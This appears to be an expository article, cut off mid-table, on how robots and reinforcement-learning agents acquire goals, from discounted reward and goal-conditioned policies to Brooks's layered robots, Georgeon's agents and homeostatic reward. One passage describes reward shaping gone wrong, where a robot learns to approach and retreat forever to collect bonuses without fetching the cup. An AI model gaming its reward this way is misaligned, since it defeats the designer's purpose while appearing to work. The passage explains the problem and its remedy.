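# How robots and reinforcement-learning agents acquire goals through perception and action

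## What a goal is in a machine that perceives and acts

Robots and software agents act on what they sense, and people routinely describe them as having goals, such as reaching a charging dock or winning a game. A designer may write a goal down as a score for the machine to raise, or a goal may follow from a need built into the machine's body, such as keeping a battery charged. Some agents set their own goals from experience, others receive them from people in words, and training sometimes produces a goal that nobody intended. Research on the subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and on embodied robotics, a group of traditions that explain a robot's behaviour by its body and its continuing interaction with its surroundings. Researchers in both fields use the word "goal" in more than one sense.

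### The loop of perception and action

A household robot with a camera, wheels and a gripper has the job of fetching a cup from the kitchen and setting it on a table in the next room. At each moment the robot receives an observation, made up of a camera image and the angles of its joints. It then takes an action, such as turning its wheels, which changes the camera image in the next observation. Murphy (2025) builds his survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, on this loop between an agent and its environment. An agent here is any system that receives observations and takes actions whose results then affect it. The robot can rarely tell where it is from one image, since a door is visible from many places in a house, so it also keeps an internal state that it updates with each observation.

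An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and is often a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. For the cup robot, a designer might set the reward at 1 when the cup arrives on the table, which ends the attempt, and at 0 for every step before that. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another common arrangement, in which the agent receives a small negative reward for each step until it reaches the target state. If that negative reward is the same for every step, the shortest route to the target earns the highest total reward.

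The agent learns to accumulate reward over time. The usual measure is the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, each shrunk by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away then counts as 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and at 17 steps it counts as 0.84, so the agent does better by reaching the reward sooner. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, and a robot in the hallway would have no reason to prefer the kitchen to the broom cupboard. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A robot standing in the kitchen doorway with the cup in its gripper and a robot with an empty gripper have both collected no reward yet, but the first robot's situation has the higher value.

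So far the cup is built into the reward, so a robot that should bring a book needs a different reward and must be trained again. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the goal as an input alongside the observation, so one network can pursue many goals. Murphy defines the corresponding reward as 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. A graded version measures how similar the two are, for instance by comparing a camera image with a sentence that describes the desired scene. In the standard formal model the environment sends the reward, but the agent can compute this kind of reward itself by comparing its internal state with its current goal. Such an agent could in principle also choose its own goals.

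Fetching a cup involves getting to the kitchen and opening a cupboard. These are subgoals, which an agent pursues because reaching them helps it reach another goal. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) showed how an agent can plan with multi-step courses of action ("options") as well as single movements, and proposed a notion of subgoal for improving the options. Designers can also speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a subgoal, but the agent may then learn the wrong behaviour. If a robot gets a bonus for every step towards the cupboard and loses nothing for backing away, its best policy may be to approach and retreat forever without fetching the cup. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the remedy, which Ng and colleagues proved correct in 1999. The bonus has to be the difference between two "potentials", numbers assigned to the situations before and after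 the step, so that backing away cancels the bonus for approaching. The best policy with the bonuses is then still the best one for fetching the cup.

### Target, quantity and regularity

"Goal" can mean a target outcome, such as the cup being on the table; a quantity to increase, such as the return; or a regularity that an observer sees in behaviour, such as the robot eventually bringing the cup no matter where the cup started. All three coincide in the cup robot as long as everything works, which makes them easy to confuse, but they differ in a thermostat.

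A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a target. It compares its sensor's reading with this set point, the value at which it should keep the temperature, and switches the heating on when the reading is too low. It has no quantity to increase, since it keeps no score that a second winter of steady warmth could add to. Whether an observer sees a regularity in the room's temperature depends on circumstances. In a heatwave, the room may climb to 30 while the target stays at 20. If the sensor is mounted above a radiator, an observer who measures the rest of the room may find it steady at 16, even though the device does not store that value.

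Suppose a learning controller replaces the thermostat and receives one penalty for fuel burnt and another for complaints from the occupants. This controller has a quantity to increase but no stored target temperature. After training, the room might settle at 18.5 degrees, where the two penalties balance, and an observer would again see a goal that nobody wrote down.

The idea that a machine can have a purpose, in the way a thermostat has a target, owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They explained this through negative feedback, in which the error that still separates an object from its goal controls what the object does next. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's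 attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. By the essay's definition, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful but a clock is not, because the clock's movement, though orderly, is not directed at a final condition. The feedback need not be continuous. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful even though the frog gets no correction once the movement has begun, but they held that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time.

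One of their examples closely resembles the cup robot. A person who lifts a glass of water to the mouth chooses the purpose, and the muscle movements follow without separate commands. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a machine whose feedback is badly damped, so that it overshoots its target slightly more each time.

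Their definition combines two senses of "goal". Feedback is a fact about the mechanism, but the phrase "may be interpreted" makes having a goal depend on an observer, and they admitted that the wording was vague. Later work has developed the observer-based sense, mostly through the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) contrasts this with the physical stance, which means predicting a system from the laws that govern its parts.

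Which stance fits better may depend on which gives the simpler description, and *Agents and Devices* (2018) works through cases. Physics better describes a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the path is a parabola. A goal better describes the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win" takes four words and a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally short. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) seems right to conclude that even if a thermostat lacks something that real agents have, a theory should explain in what sense it behaves as though it were an agent.

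It is hard to tell from behaviour alone what goal a system has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, who call behaviour goal-directed to the extent that it can be predicted well by assuming it optimises a given utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is). By this definition, a mouse that walks steadily to the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But the mouse could be walking there to get that piece of cheese, to get any cheese, to stop being hungry, or to store cheese for later. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for some looks the same as one that is wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and that such scores show only how well a formal model fits the system.

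Their argument is strongest when nobody can identify a machine's target by inspecting its insides. A thermostat has a dial that shows its target, but a trained neural network has nothing similar, and attempts to find goals in its internal activity run into the same question of how specifically to define the goal. A robot that has only ever fetched the cup from one shelf may have learned to bring the cup or to bring whatever is on that shelf, and nobody can tell which from its training record.

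Some accounts locate the regularity in the machine's interaction with the world, without reference to an observer. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as transient attractors, which are conditions that the whole process of sensing and acting tends towards for a time.

### A definition of the target outcome

Rolf and Asada's *Where do goals come from?* (2014) gives a definition that suits robots well: a goal is "an equivalence set of world states" that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve as a result of its own action. An equivalence set is a group of states that count as the same. If the goal is to have the cup on the table, the set includes states where the cup's handle points left or right and where the room is warm or cold.

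The definition keeps out several neighbours of goals:

- Mere improvement is not a goal. "Do better" or "increase the reward" names no particular value to reach, so there is no point at which the agent has achieved it.
- A sunny day is only a wish, because no action of the agent can bring it about.
- That a cup affords grasping, throwing or holding a plant is a possibility for action, which psychologists and roboticists call an affordance. Affordances cover everything that an agent could do with an object, whether or not it has any desire to do it.

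The standard objective of reinforcement learning, to accumulate more reward, then fails to count as a goal. Rolf and Asada accept this. They treat goals as abstractions from an underlying reward system. The reward supplies the desire, and the goal describes what the reward is about. They also base a method for learning goals on this idea. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually assume instead, as *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) puts it, that all goals can be expressed as the maximisation of value. Abel and Ho regard reward as one of several languages for goals and note that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. If the cup robot received 100 for the cup instead of 1, its best policy would stay the same.

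Rolf and Asada add that an agent must be able to detect the effect of its action and express it in the same terms as its goal, because it compares the two. A robot reaching for a cup, for example, has to find both its hand and the cup in the camera image. Something must also determine which goal is active. They propose that any one processing system has a single active goal at a time, and that a context, such as a sight or an internal state, triggers it. In the robots they surveyed, designers had hand-crafted both the variable to control and the mechanism that selects its target.

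The word "desires" is still awkward for machines. A thermostat meets most of the definition, but any desire for 20 degrees belongs to the householder. A more neutral definition keeps the useful part: a goal is a set of outcomes that an agent acts to bring about, ignoring differences that do not matter to the agent.

### Learning to reach a goal and acquiring one

The cup robot may need thousands of attempts before it fetches reliably. Its policy changes over those attempts from aimless driving to a direct run for the cupboard, but its goal stays the same, because the designer put it into the reward before the first attempt. Even a robot that sets its own practice targets may have acquired less of a goal of its own than it seems to. Rolf and Asada note that methods of this kind choose goals only to train a skill, and don't explain how an agent should choose goals in response to its surroundings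 or which variable it should control.

*Subjective functions* (2025) formally separates learning to reach a goal from choosing one. At the lower level, the agent learns to reach a given state, with a reward of 1 on arrival. At the upper level, choosing a goal is itself an action, which a "meta-policy" selects according to the agent's internal state. Fixing the goal first leaves the lower level with a much smaller problem to solve. In these terms, the agent acquires goals at the upper level, but it chooses them from a goal space that is given in advance. The goal space consists of the set of possible goals, which in this model are the states of the task, and the way they are represented.

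An agent can also learn a route without learning what the route is for. Psychologists test for this in animals by devaluation, which means taking away what made an outcome rewarding. In Abel and Ho's version, an experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned to run. If the rat stops going to the old spot after little further training, that is evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps going there is showing a habit. For Abel and Ho, the way goals readily combine with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They distinguish goals from habits and desires by a different property: a goal can rationally control or override behaviour that would otherwise not be rational. Habits may not be rational, and desires may not affect behaviour. The equivalent test for the robot is to put the cup in the dishwasher and see whether the robot still drives to the cupboard.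 A failure is harder to interpret than a success, since the robot may not have seen that the cup has moved.

Machines that differ this much are easier to compare if one asks the same things of each:

1. What stood fixed in advance, through a designer's choices, the body or the training scheme?
2. What did the agent learn to pursue by perceiving and acting?
3. What, if anything, later changed the goal?

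The thermostat's maker fixed the variable and the comparison, and the householder fixed the set point. The thermostat learned nothing, and its target changes only when someone turns the dial. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat is not an agent, partly because it senses the effect of its own switching but cannot revise the goal of that switching. The cup robot with a goal-conditioned policy learns much more and gets a new goal with every request, but that goal comes from the person who asks and not from the robot's own experience.

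## Robots that act without a stored goal

A designer can identify a stored goal in both the thermostat (its dial setting) and the cup robot (its reward). In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built mobile robots that did useful things while storing little or nothing like a goal. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers of the time divided a robot's controller into a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. The planning system needed a goal, so somebody had to write one in a form it could use.

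*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's controller into layers by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors independently and produces one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer, then leaves it unchanged and adds the next. A higher layer can suppress a signal in a lower one by temporarily replacing it with its own. When the higher layer sends nothing, the lower layer's signals get through again. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

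His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers, which *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) summarises as avoiding hitting things, wandering, and exploring distant places. The avoidance layer treats each object the sonar detects as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and it moves the robot when the combined force is strong enough. With this layer alone, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it through a doorway. The second layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusts it to avoid obstacles.

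Allen's third layer does store a goal. It looks for a corridor of free space and passes an angle and a distance to another module. That module steers the robot there, tracks how far it has travelled, and stops when it is close. Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built a purer example of a robot that acts without a stored goal.

### An arm that fetches cans

Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, roamed the building looking for empty soda cans. Connell (1988), in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller*, describes its arm, which ran 15 separate behaviours on eight small processors. He grouped them into six levels:

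- **Grip** opens the hand by default, closes it when something breaks a light beam between the fingers, and opens it again when the fingertips or wrist meet resistance.
- **Cradle** reduces the force of the grip when it gets too high.
- **Local** moves the hand towards nearby objects, lifts it over them, backs it away from walls and freezes it when the finger beam changes.
- **Skim** brings the hand out, lowers it and makes it hop along a surface.
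- **Park** brings a stopped hand back to a resting place near the body.
- **Path** lifts the hand before it comes back, and stops it from reaching too far.

Suppose the robot has parked in front of a table with a can on it. One behaviour blocks the arm until the base has been still for a short time. The hand then rises nearly to the top of its range and descends until switches on the fingertips touch the table. Each contact makes the hand bounce up, move forward and come down slightly until it touches again, so it hops across the table.

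Two infrared beams cross about two inches in front of the hand. When either beam detects something, a behaviour called EXTEND pushes the hand forward. When an object reaches the crossing point, a second behaviour, OVER, takes priority and drives the hand straight up. Above the top of the can the reflection disappears and OVER stops, but EXTEND continues for a moment after its last signal. This moves the hand forward over the can, which passes between the fingers and breaks the finger beam, and the hand closes. The arm stays still while the hand closes because the fingers are slow. When the hand has stopped away from its resting place, this triggers the behaviours that lift it and bring it back, holding the can.

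No part of the controller describes a can, though an onlooker would say that the arm searched for a can, found one and fetched it. The hand closes on anything that breaks the beam, including a person's hand. One behaviour then freezes the arm, and the homing behaviour brings it back because it responds to a stopped arm, whatever the reason. The first behaviour sends the second no request for retrieval. Connell calls this communication through the world. He originally wrote the homing behaviour as a way of giving up when the arm got stuck or reached the limit of its range, and then found that it would also deliver cans.

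The arm's controller does store two targets, the resting place and a limit on grip force, and each works much like a thermostat's set point. But it has no record of the outcome that the whole sequence of movements serves, which is a can beside the body. As Connell wired the arm, a hand that lost its can on the way back would still return to its resting place, because nothing checks whether the hand still holds the can.

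So the goal of collecting cans exists in a description of the arm, by Connell or an onlooker. One of Brooks's starting assumptions in 1986 was similar: complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment, and the complexity may be an observer's attribution. The University at Buffalo's *Brooks*, a set of notes on his work, connects his later remark that representations appear only "in the eye or mind of the observer" with Dennett's intentional stance. The arm is a good test of that stance because "it wants the can" predicts most of what the arm does on a table of cans but fails when somebody puts a hand in the way.

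### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case in 1987 with Pengi, a program that plays the arcade game Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and can kick a block so it slides into a pursuing bee. Pengi responds from moment to moment to things like "the bee that is chasing me", whereas a conventional planner would give each bee and block a name and a position, then search for a series of moves that ends well.

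Agre and Chapman used the term "indexical-functional aspects" for descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me", and Connell applied the idea to Herbert's arm. Connell explains that "functional" means the system picks a thing out by how it uses it, not by the thing's own properties, and "indexical" means that instances are more or less interchangeable. If one bee stops chasing and another starts, the new one becomes "the bee that is chasing me" and the same response applies. Pengi can therefore look as if it is pursuing a particular bee without recording which bee it is. For Herbert's arm, the equivalent description is "the thing between my fingers".

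### Likes and dislikes for interactions

Allen, Herbert's arm and Pengi do not learn, because their designers wired in every response. Olivier Georgeon has worked on agents that also have no stored goal but do learn. *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, by Georgeon and Sakellariou, uses the interaction, an action together with its result, as its basic unit. Trying to move and succeeding is one interaction, and trying to move and hitting a wall is another. The designer builds in the agent's likes and dislikes by giving each interaction a fixed number, and the agent tends to seek interactions with positive numbers and avoid those with negative ones.

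The IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, a page of Georgeon's teaching material, contrasts interactional motivation with the usual reward. To make an agent seek food, a designer normally attaches a reward to the states of the world in which the agent reaches food. In interactional motivation, the designer attaches a positive value to biting something and finding that it tastes good. The designer doesn't have to say which things are food, and the agent can discover new ones.

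In one experiment, the agent was placed in a winding corridor on a grid. It had six actions: move forward, turn left or right, and touch the square ahead, to the left or to the right. Each action returned one bit, so there were twelve possible interactions.

| Interaction | Value |
|---|---|
| Move forward | +10 |
| Bump into a wall | −10 |
| Turn (left or right) towards an empty square | 0 |
| Turn (left or right) towards a wall | −5 |
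| Touch a wall (ahead, left or right) | 0 |
| Touch an empty square (ahead, left or right) | −1 |

The agent stores sequences of interactions, and the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its parts. When its recent experience matches the beginning of a stored sequence, it can predict what is likely to follow and choose accordingly. With the values in the table, learning goes roughly like this:

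1. The agent tries to move. Sometimes it moves (+10) and sometimes it bumps (−10), and at first it cannot tell which to expect.
2. On some occasions it happens to touch the square ahead beforehand. "Touch empty square, move forward" is worth −1 + 10 = 9, and "touch wall, bump" is worth 0 − 10 = −10.
3. The next time it touches a wall ahead, this matches the start of the bad sequence, so it tries something other than moving. If it turns right towards an empty square and then moves, it gets 0 + 10 = 10.
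4. It joins short sequences into longer ones. By steps 116 to 120 of the run that Georgeon and Sakellariou print, it had a routine for corners: touch the wall on the left, touch the wall ahead, touch the empty square on the right, turn right, move forward. The total is 0 + 0 − 1 + 0 + 10 = 9.

Touching the square ahead loses the agent 1 point if the square is empty and saves it 10 if there is a wall. Leaving aside the time it takes, touching first is worthwhile unless the agent meets more than ten empty squares for every wall. The agent came to touch regularly before moving, and did not move forward after touching a wall. Its program does not label touching as sensing or moving as travel. Touching an empty square has a small negative value in the table, but the agent came to seek it because of what it led to, so in the vocabulary of goals it had acquired a subgoal.

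In a second experiment, based loosely on the eyesight of horseshoe crabs, the agent had two one-pixel "eyes" and moved in an open space. It received a reward of +15 when a target appeared in an eye, +10 when the target grew, +15 when the agent reached it and −15 when the target disappeared. In one run the agent learned to go straight ahead while the target grew in its right eye, and to keep going until it had passed the target and lost sight of it. It then made a U-turn, went back a step, turned towards the target and reached it. In other runs the agent approached in a staircase pattern. Each agent kept its own strategy when the experimenters put new targets on the board, and an observer would naturally say it was hunting them.

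### Judging them without a target

An agent without a task can't be scored on how well it does one. Brooks wanted robots that could survive for days, weeks or months without help. In 1986 he reported that a robot had run for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. Some years later, he wrote in *New Approaches to Robotics* that there was still vigorous discussion about how to compare such robots with conventional ones.

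Georgeon and Sakellariou propose a list of behavioural criteria instead of a performance measure. The agent should:

- get better at enacting interactions it likes;
- put up with disliked ones that lead to something better;
- tell apart situations that look the same at a single moment;
- act in order to find out about its situation;
- adapt to new situations without losing what it has learned;
- develop habits that differ from one run to the next.

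The experimenters judged from the activity traces that at least one of the two agents met each of these criteria except adapting to new situations, which neither experiment tested. Their judgment is weaker evidence than a score would be, because they had also designed the agents. They also didn't run an ordinary reinforcement learner in the same grids to see whether it would behave differently. The first criterion, that the agent's total value goes up, is still close to a performance measure.

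Both approaches showed their limits fairly early. Brooks's 1986 plan had eight levels of competence, and at the highest the robot would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. He had built the lowest two levels and part of the third. In 1988 Connell saw no limit on the size of such systems, but his account of 15 behaviours shows how they interfere with each other. For example, the behaviour that limits grip force needed an extra check on the direction of the fingers to keep the hand from sticking open or closed.

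Starzyk argues in *Motivation in Embodied Intelligence* that the difficulty is built into the architecture. Each added layer demands exponentially more design effort and a fuller understanding of what the robot already does, and there is no mechanism for developing higher skills from lower ones. He considers the architecture a clever way to build reactive robots but does not think it could scale up to human-level intelligence. A different objection, in the Buffalo notes, is that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all require concepts, and therefore representations. Brooks answered that recent systems had shown plans, goals and learning without the central symbolic representations of traditional AI. He thus conceded that more capable robots may need goals of some kind, and disputed only their form.

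Georgeon's agents have trouble with space. The corridor agent did poorly in open areas because it learned the order of events but had no way to learn which things are next to each other. The hunting agent stopped pursuing a target once a wall hid it. *Artificial Interactionism* (2022), a later statement of the approach, treats the agent's inputs as outcomes of its own control loops rather than as readings of the world, but it still demonstrates only basic learning in a simulated environment.

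### Hidden goals and renamed rewards

One objection is that these robots do have goals, which the designer built implicitly into their layers. Connell wanted his robot to fetch cans, and he arranged the sensors and priorities until the arm did so. Starzyk says of Brooks's robots in general that a designer determines their goals in advance, as well as how they choose between them.

*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of Brooks's work, quotes him as rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine" while allowing partial models of the world. The designer's purpose explains how the robot is wired, but the robot doesn't use that purpose when it acts. Connell's homing behaviour supports this, because it ended up doing something different in the robot from what he had built it to do.

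This reply answers the question of where the goal is stored, but it doesn't explain how a robot might acquire one. Starzyk is right on that second question. Connell fixed everything in advance, so the arm learned nothing, and only rewiring could have changed what it did.

The objection still applies to Georgeon's agents, but less strongly. Georgeon and Sakellariou choose the values to get interesting behaviour, and they point out that an agent with a positive value for turning would learn to spin on the spot. They compare the designer's role to that of evolution, which gave animals their senses and tendencies. But the agents did acquire the corner routine and the U-turn, since the values do not specify either one and different runs produced different strategies from the same values.

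The other objection is that a liked interaction is a reward under another name. Georgeon and Sakellariou largely agree, accepting that their method can count as learning a policy that tends to maximise a reward function over time. They defend the new term on two grounds. First, "reward" suggests that the agent acts for the sake of an outcome, whereas their agent enacts interactions for their own sake. Second, they argue that the standard algorithms need a designer to specify in advance the states of the world, or a way of estimating them, whereas their agent starts without a list of states.

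The first ground is mostly a matter of wording. A number that arrives after each action and shapes later choices is a reward in the ordinary technical sense, whether the designer computes it from a location on the grid or from a bump. The second ground holds for the algorithms they discuss but not for reinforcement learning in general, because an agent can build up an internal state from its own observations, as the cup robot does. A designer could also give an ordinary reinforcement learner a reward for tasting good food. It is still a useful rule to attach the reward to what the agent does and feels rather than to states that only the designer can identify.

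Whichever name is used, the numbers stay as the designer set them. Georgeon and Sakellariou note that their agent could not seek food when hungry and water when thirsty. They leave it to later work to make an agent's likes vary with an internal condition such as hunger.

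## Simulated animals whose goals come from bodily needs

For food to be rewarding only when an agent is hungry, the reward must depend on the state of the agent's body. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to repeat actions that reduce a "drive" such as hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward that a reinforcement-learning agent can calculate. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

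The agent's internal state, H, is a list of numbers, one for each variable its body has to regulate. The set point, H*, lists the ideal values of the same variables. The drive, D, is a single number that grows as the internal state moves away from the set point:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The modeller chooses the exponents m and n. If both are 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the set point. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

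r = β(D now − D next)

Here β is a positive constant that sets the scale of the reward.

### The same meal, hungry and full

Suppose an agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 10. A meal adds 4 units. The agent's drive is the square of the gap between its energy and the set point, and β is 1.

| Energy before meal | Energy after meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
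| 2 | 6 | 64 | 16 | +48 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | +16 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The meal is the same in every row, but its reward is positive for a hungry agent and negative for a full one. Squaring the gap makes food more valuable to a very hungry agent than to a slightly hungry one. Without the squaring, the first two meals would each earn a reward of 4.

Needs also compete. Keramati and Gutkin produce this effect by choosing exponents with n > m > 1. Take n = 4 and m = 2, which gives the squared drive in the table when there is only one variable, and add water as a second variable. An agent that is 4 units short of water and has enough energy receives a reward of 16 for a drink that makes up the shortfall. If it is also 8 units short of energy, the same drink lowers its drive only from about 66 to 64, for a reward of about 2. Rolf and Asada required that something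 determine which goal is active. In this agent the drive does so, because the most urgent need greatly reduces the reward for meeting the others until it is met.

### Why the agent has to discount

A reward for reducing hunger might seem to encourage an agent to starve itself so that it can enjoy a bigger meal. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this doesn't pay if the discount factor γ is below 1. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. With β = 1, the discounted return is

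G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so a policy that maximises the return also minimises the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted sum of future drives.

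Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the algebra also works for an agent that never stops, as long as its drive stays within some limit. That case matters because a body keeps burning energy and cannot rest at its set point. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to continuous time, with an internal state that drifts, so the agent has to keep acting.

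Two agents start with an energy of 2 and discount future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. The first eats two meals straight away and earns 48 + 0.9 × 16 = 62.4. The second waits one step before eating and earns 0.9 × 48 + 0.81 × 16 = 56.2, even if we ignore the energy it burns while waiting.

If γ is 1, both agents earn 64, because the intermediate drives cancel and the return is the first drive minus the last. An agent that starves until its drive reaches 100 and then eats its way back to the set point loses 36 and gains 100, which also totals 64. The reward therefore no longer favors the safe route.

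Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. In the peer reviews published with their paper, one reviewer called the argument "bizarre". An animal cannot recover from a body temperature of 45°C, so it never has to choose between staying well and overheating that far and then recovering. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. This objection seems right. A designer could instead penalize the agent at every step by the size of its current drive, and time spent away from the set point would then reduce its total reward even without discounting. The proof shows that this particular reward needs a discount, which is weak evidence about why animals discount.

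Penalizing an agent for its current drive leads to the same best policy as rewarding it for reducing that drive, provided the discount factor γ is below 1. However, the reward for drive reduction gives the agent immediate positive feedback when a meal helps. This reward works like the potential-based bonus from Ng and colleagues. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared the homeostatic rewards used in earlier studies and found that the difference in drive performed best.

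An agent that learns by trial and error might also die before it learns what to avoid. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and could move one unit up or down per trial. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed further than 61 units. An agent rarely moves many steps in the same direction by chance, and each step away from the set point makes it less likely to repeat that step. This protection depends on the steps being small, so it would not help an agent that could die from a single action, such as walking off a cliff.

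### Acting before the need arises

Unlike a thermostat, which reacts only after the temperature has changed, a reinforcement-learning agent can learn to act beforehand because its return includes later rewards. Keramati and Gutkin tested this idea against an experiment on rats by Mansfield and Cunningham (1980). Each day, the rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

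In the simulation, an agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later. Its only reward was the reduction in drive, summed with discounting over the next 24 hours. Warming up early raised the agent's temperature above its set point for a while but made the later drop smaller. The agents learned to warm themselves after the cue and, like the rats, overheated when the ethanol did not arrive. The designer had specified the set point, and the agents learned from experience to act on the cue.

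Digestion is slow, but a reward has to arrive quickly for an agent to learn from it. McFarland (1969) found that thirsty animals would learn to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin therefore calculate the reward from an estimate of what a food or drink will do to the body, based on its taste and other sensory properties. Saccharin can mislead an agent built this way because it tastes sweet but has no calories. Maximising reward keeps the body near its set point only if the estimates are right on average.

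### A four-legged forager

These agents chose between a few ready-made actions. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network to move a simulated animal with four legs and eight joints by setting the force at each joint 20 times a second. The animal lived in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. It could sense its own posture and joints, the distance to the nearest food of each colour in 20 directions, and its internal levels of two imaginary nutrients, "red" and "blue".

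Both nutrients had a set point of 0. In the basic version, each fell by 0.00015 per step, and a ball of the matching colour raised it by 0.1. The animal therefore needed a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds to keep both levels steady. It died if either level went below −1 or above +1, so overeating could also kill it. If the animal survived, an attempt lasted 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes.

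The main reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the set point. An animal whose red level was −0.3 would earn 5 for eating a red ball, and one at +0.3 would lose 7. To make training easier, the designers also subtracted small penalties for tilting the body and for using force at the joints. The animal got no extra reward for walking or for approaching food, so it had to learn to do both from the meals they led to.

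The experimenters wanted to know whether such an animal would balance its diet over a long period as real animals do. Nutritional biologists study this by giving an animal a single food with the wrong mixture of nutrients, so that it has to eat too much of one or too little of the other. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of red and 10 of blue, and each bite contains 2 of red and 1 of blue. Biologists have described three patterns:

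- **Closest distance:** the animal stops at the point on its diet nearest to the target, which is 12 red and 6 blue.
- **Equal distance:** it stops when the excess of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, at about 13.3 red and 6.7 blue.
- **No interaction:** it eats until it has enough of one nutrient and ignores the other. If it ignores red, it stops at 20 red and 10 blue.

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced these patterns by changing the animal's metabolism but not the reward function. To produce the "equal distance" pattern, they made the body convert a surplus of one nutrient into whichever was lacking. To produce "no interaction", they made it discard one nutrient immediately, so that nutrient's level never changed. They could also shift the animal's long-term diet by giving the two needs different weights.

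How much of each food the simulated animal sought depended on its body as well as its reward. The experiment is weaker evidence about real animals, because the designers wrote each metabolism with the known patterns in mind. It shows that such a metabolism is enough to produce the pattern, but other mechanisms might be too.

### When a partner's hunger counts

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked when an agent that regulates its own body will help another. They based their simplest experiment on studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. It drops from High to Low with a probability of 0.1 per step and returns to High only when the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent's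 energy stays Low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man also added half of the Partner's drive to it:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

| Condition | Possessor observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
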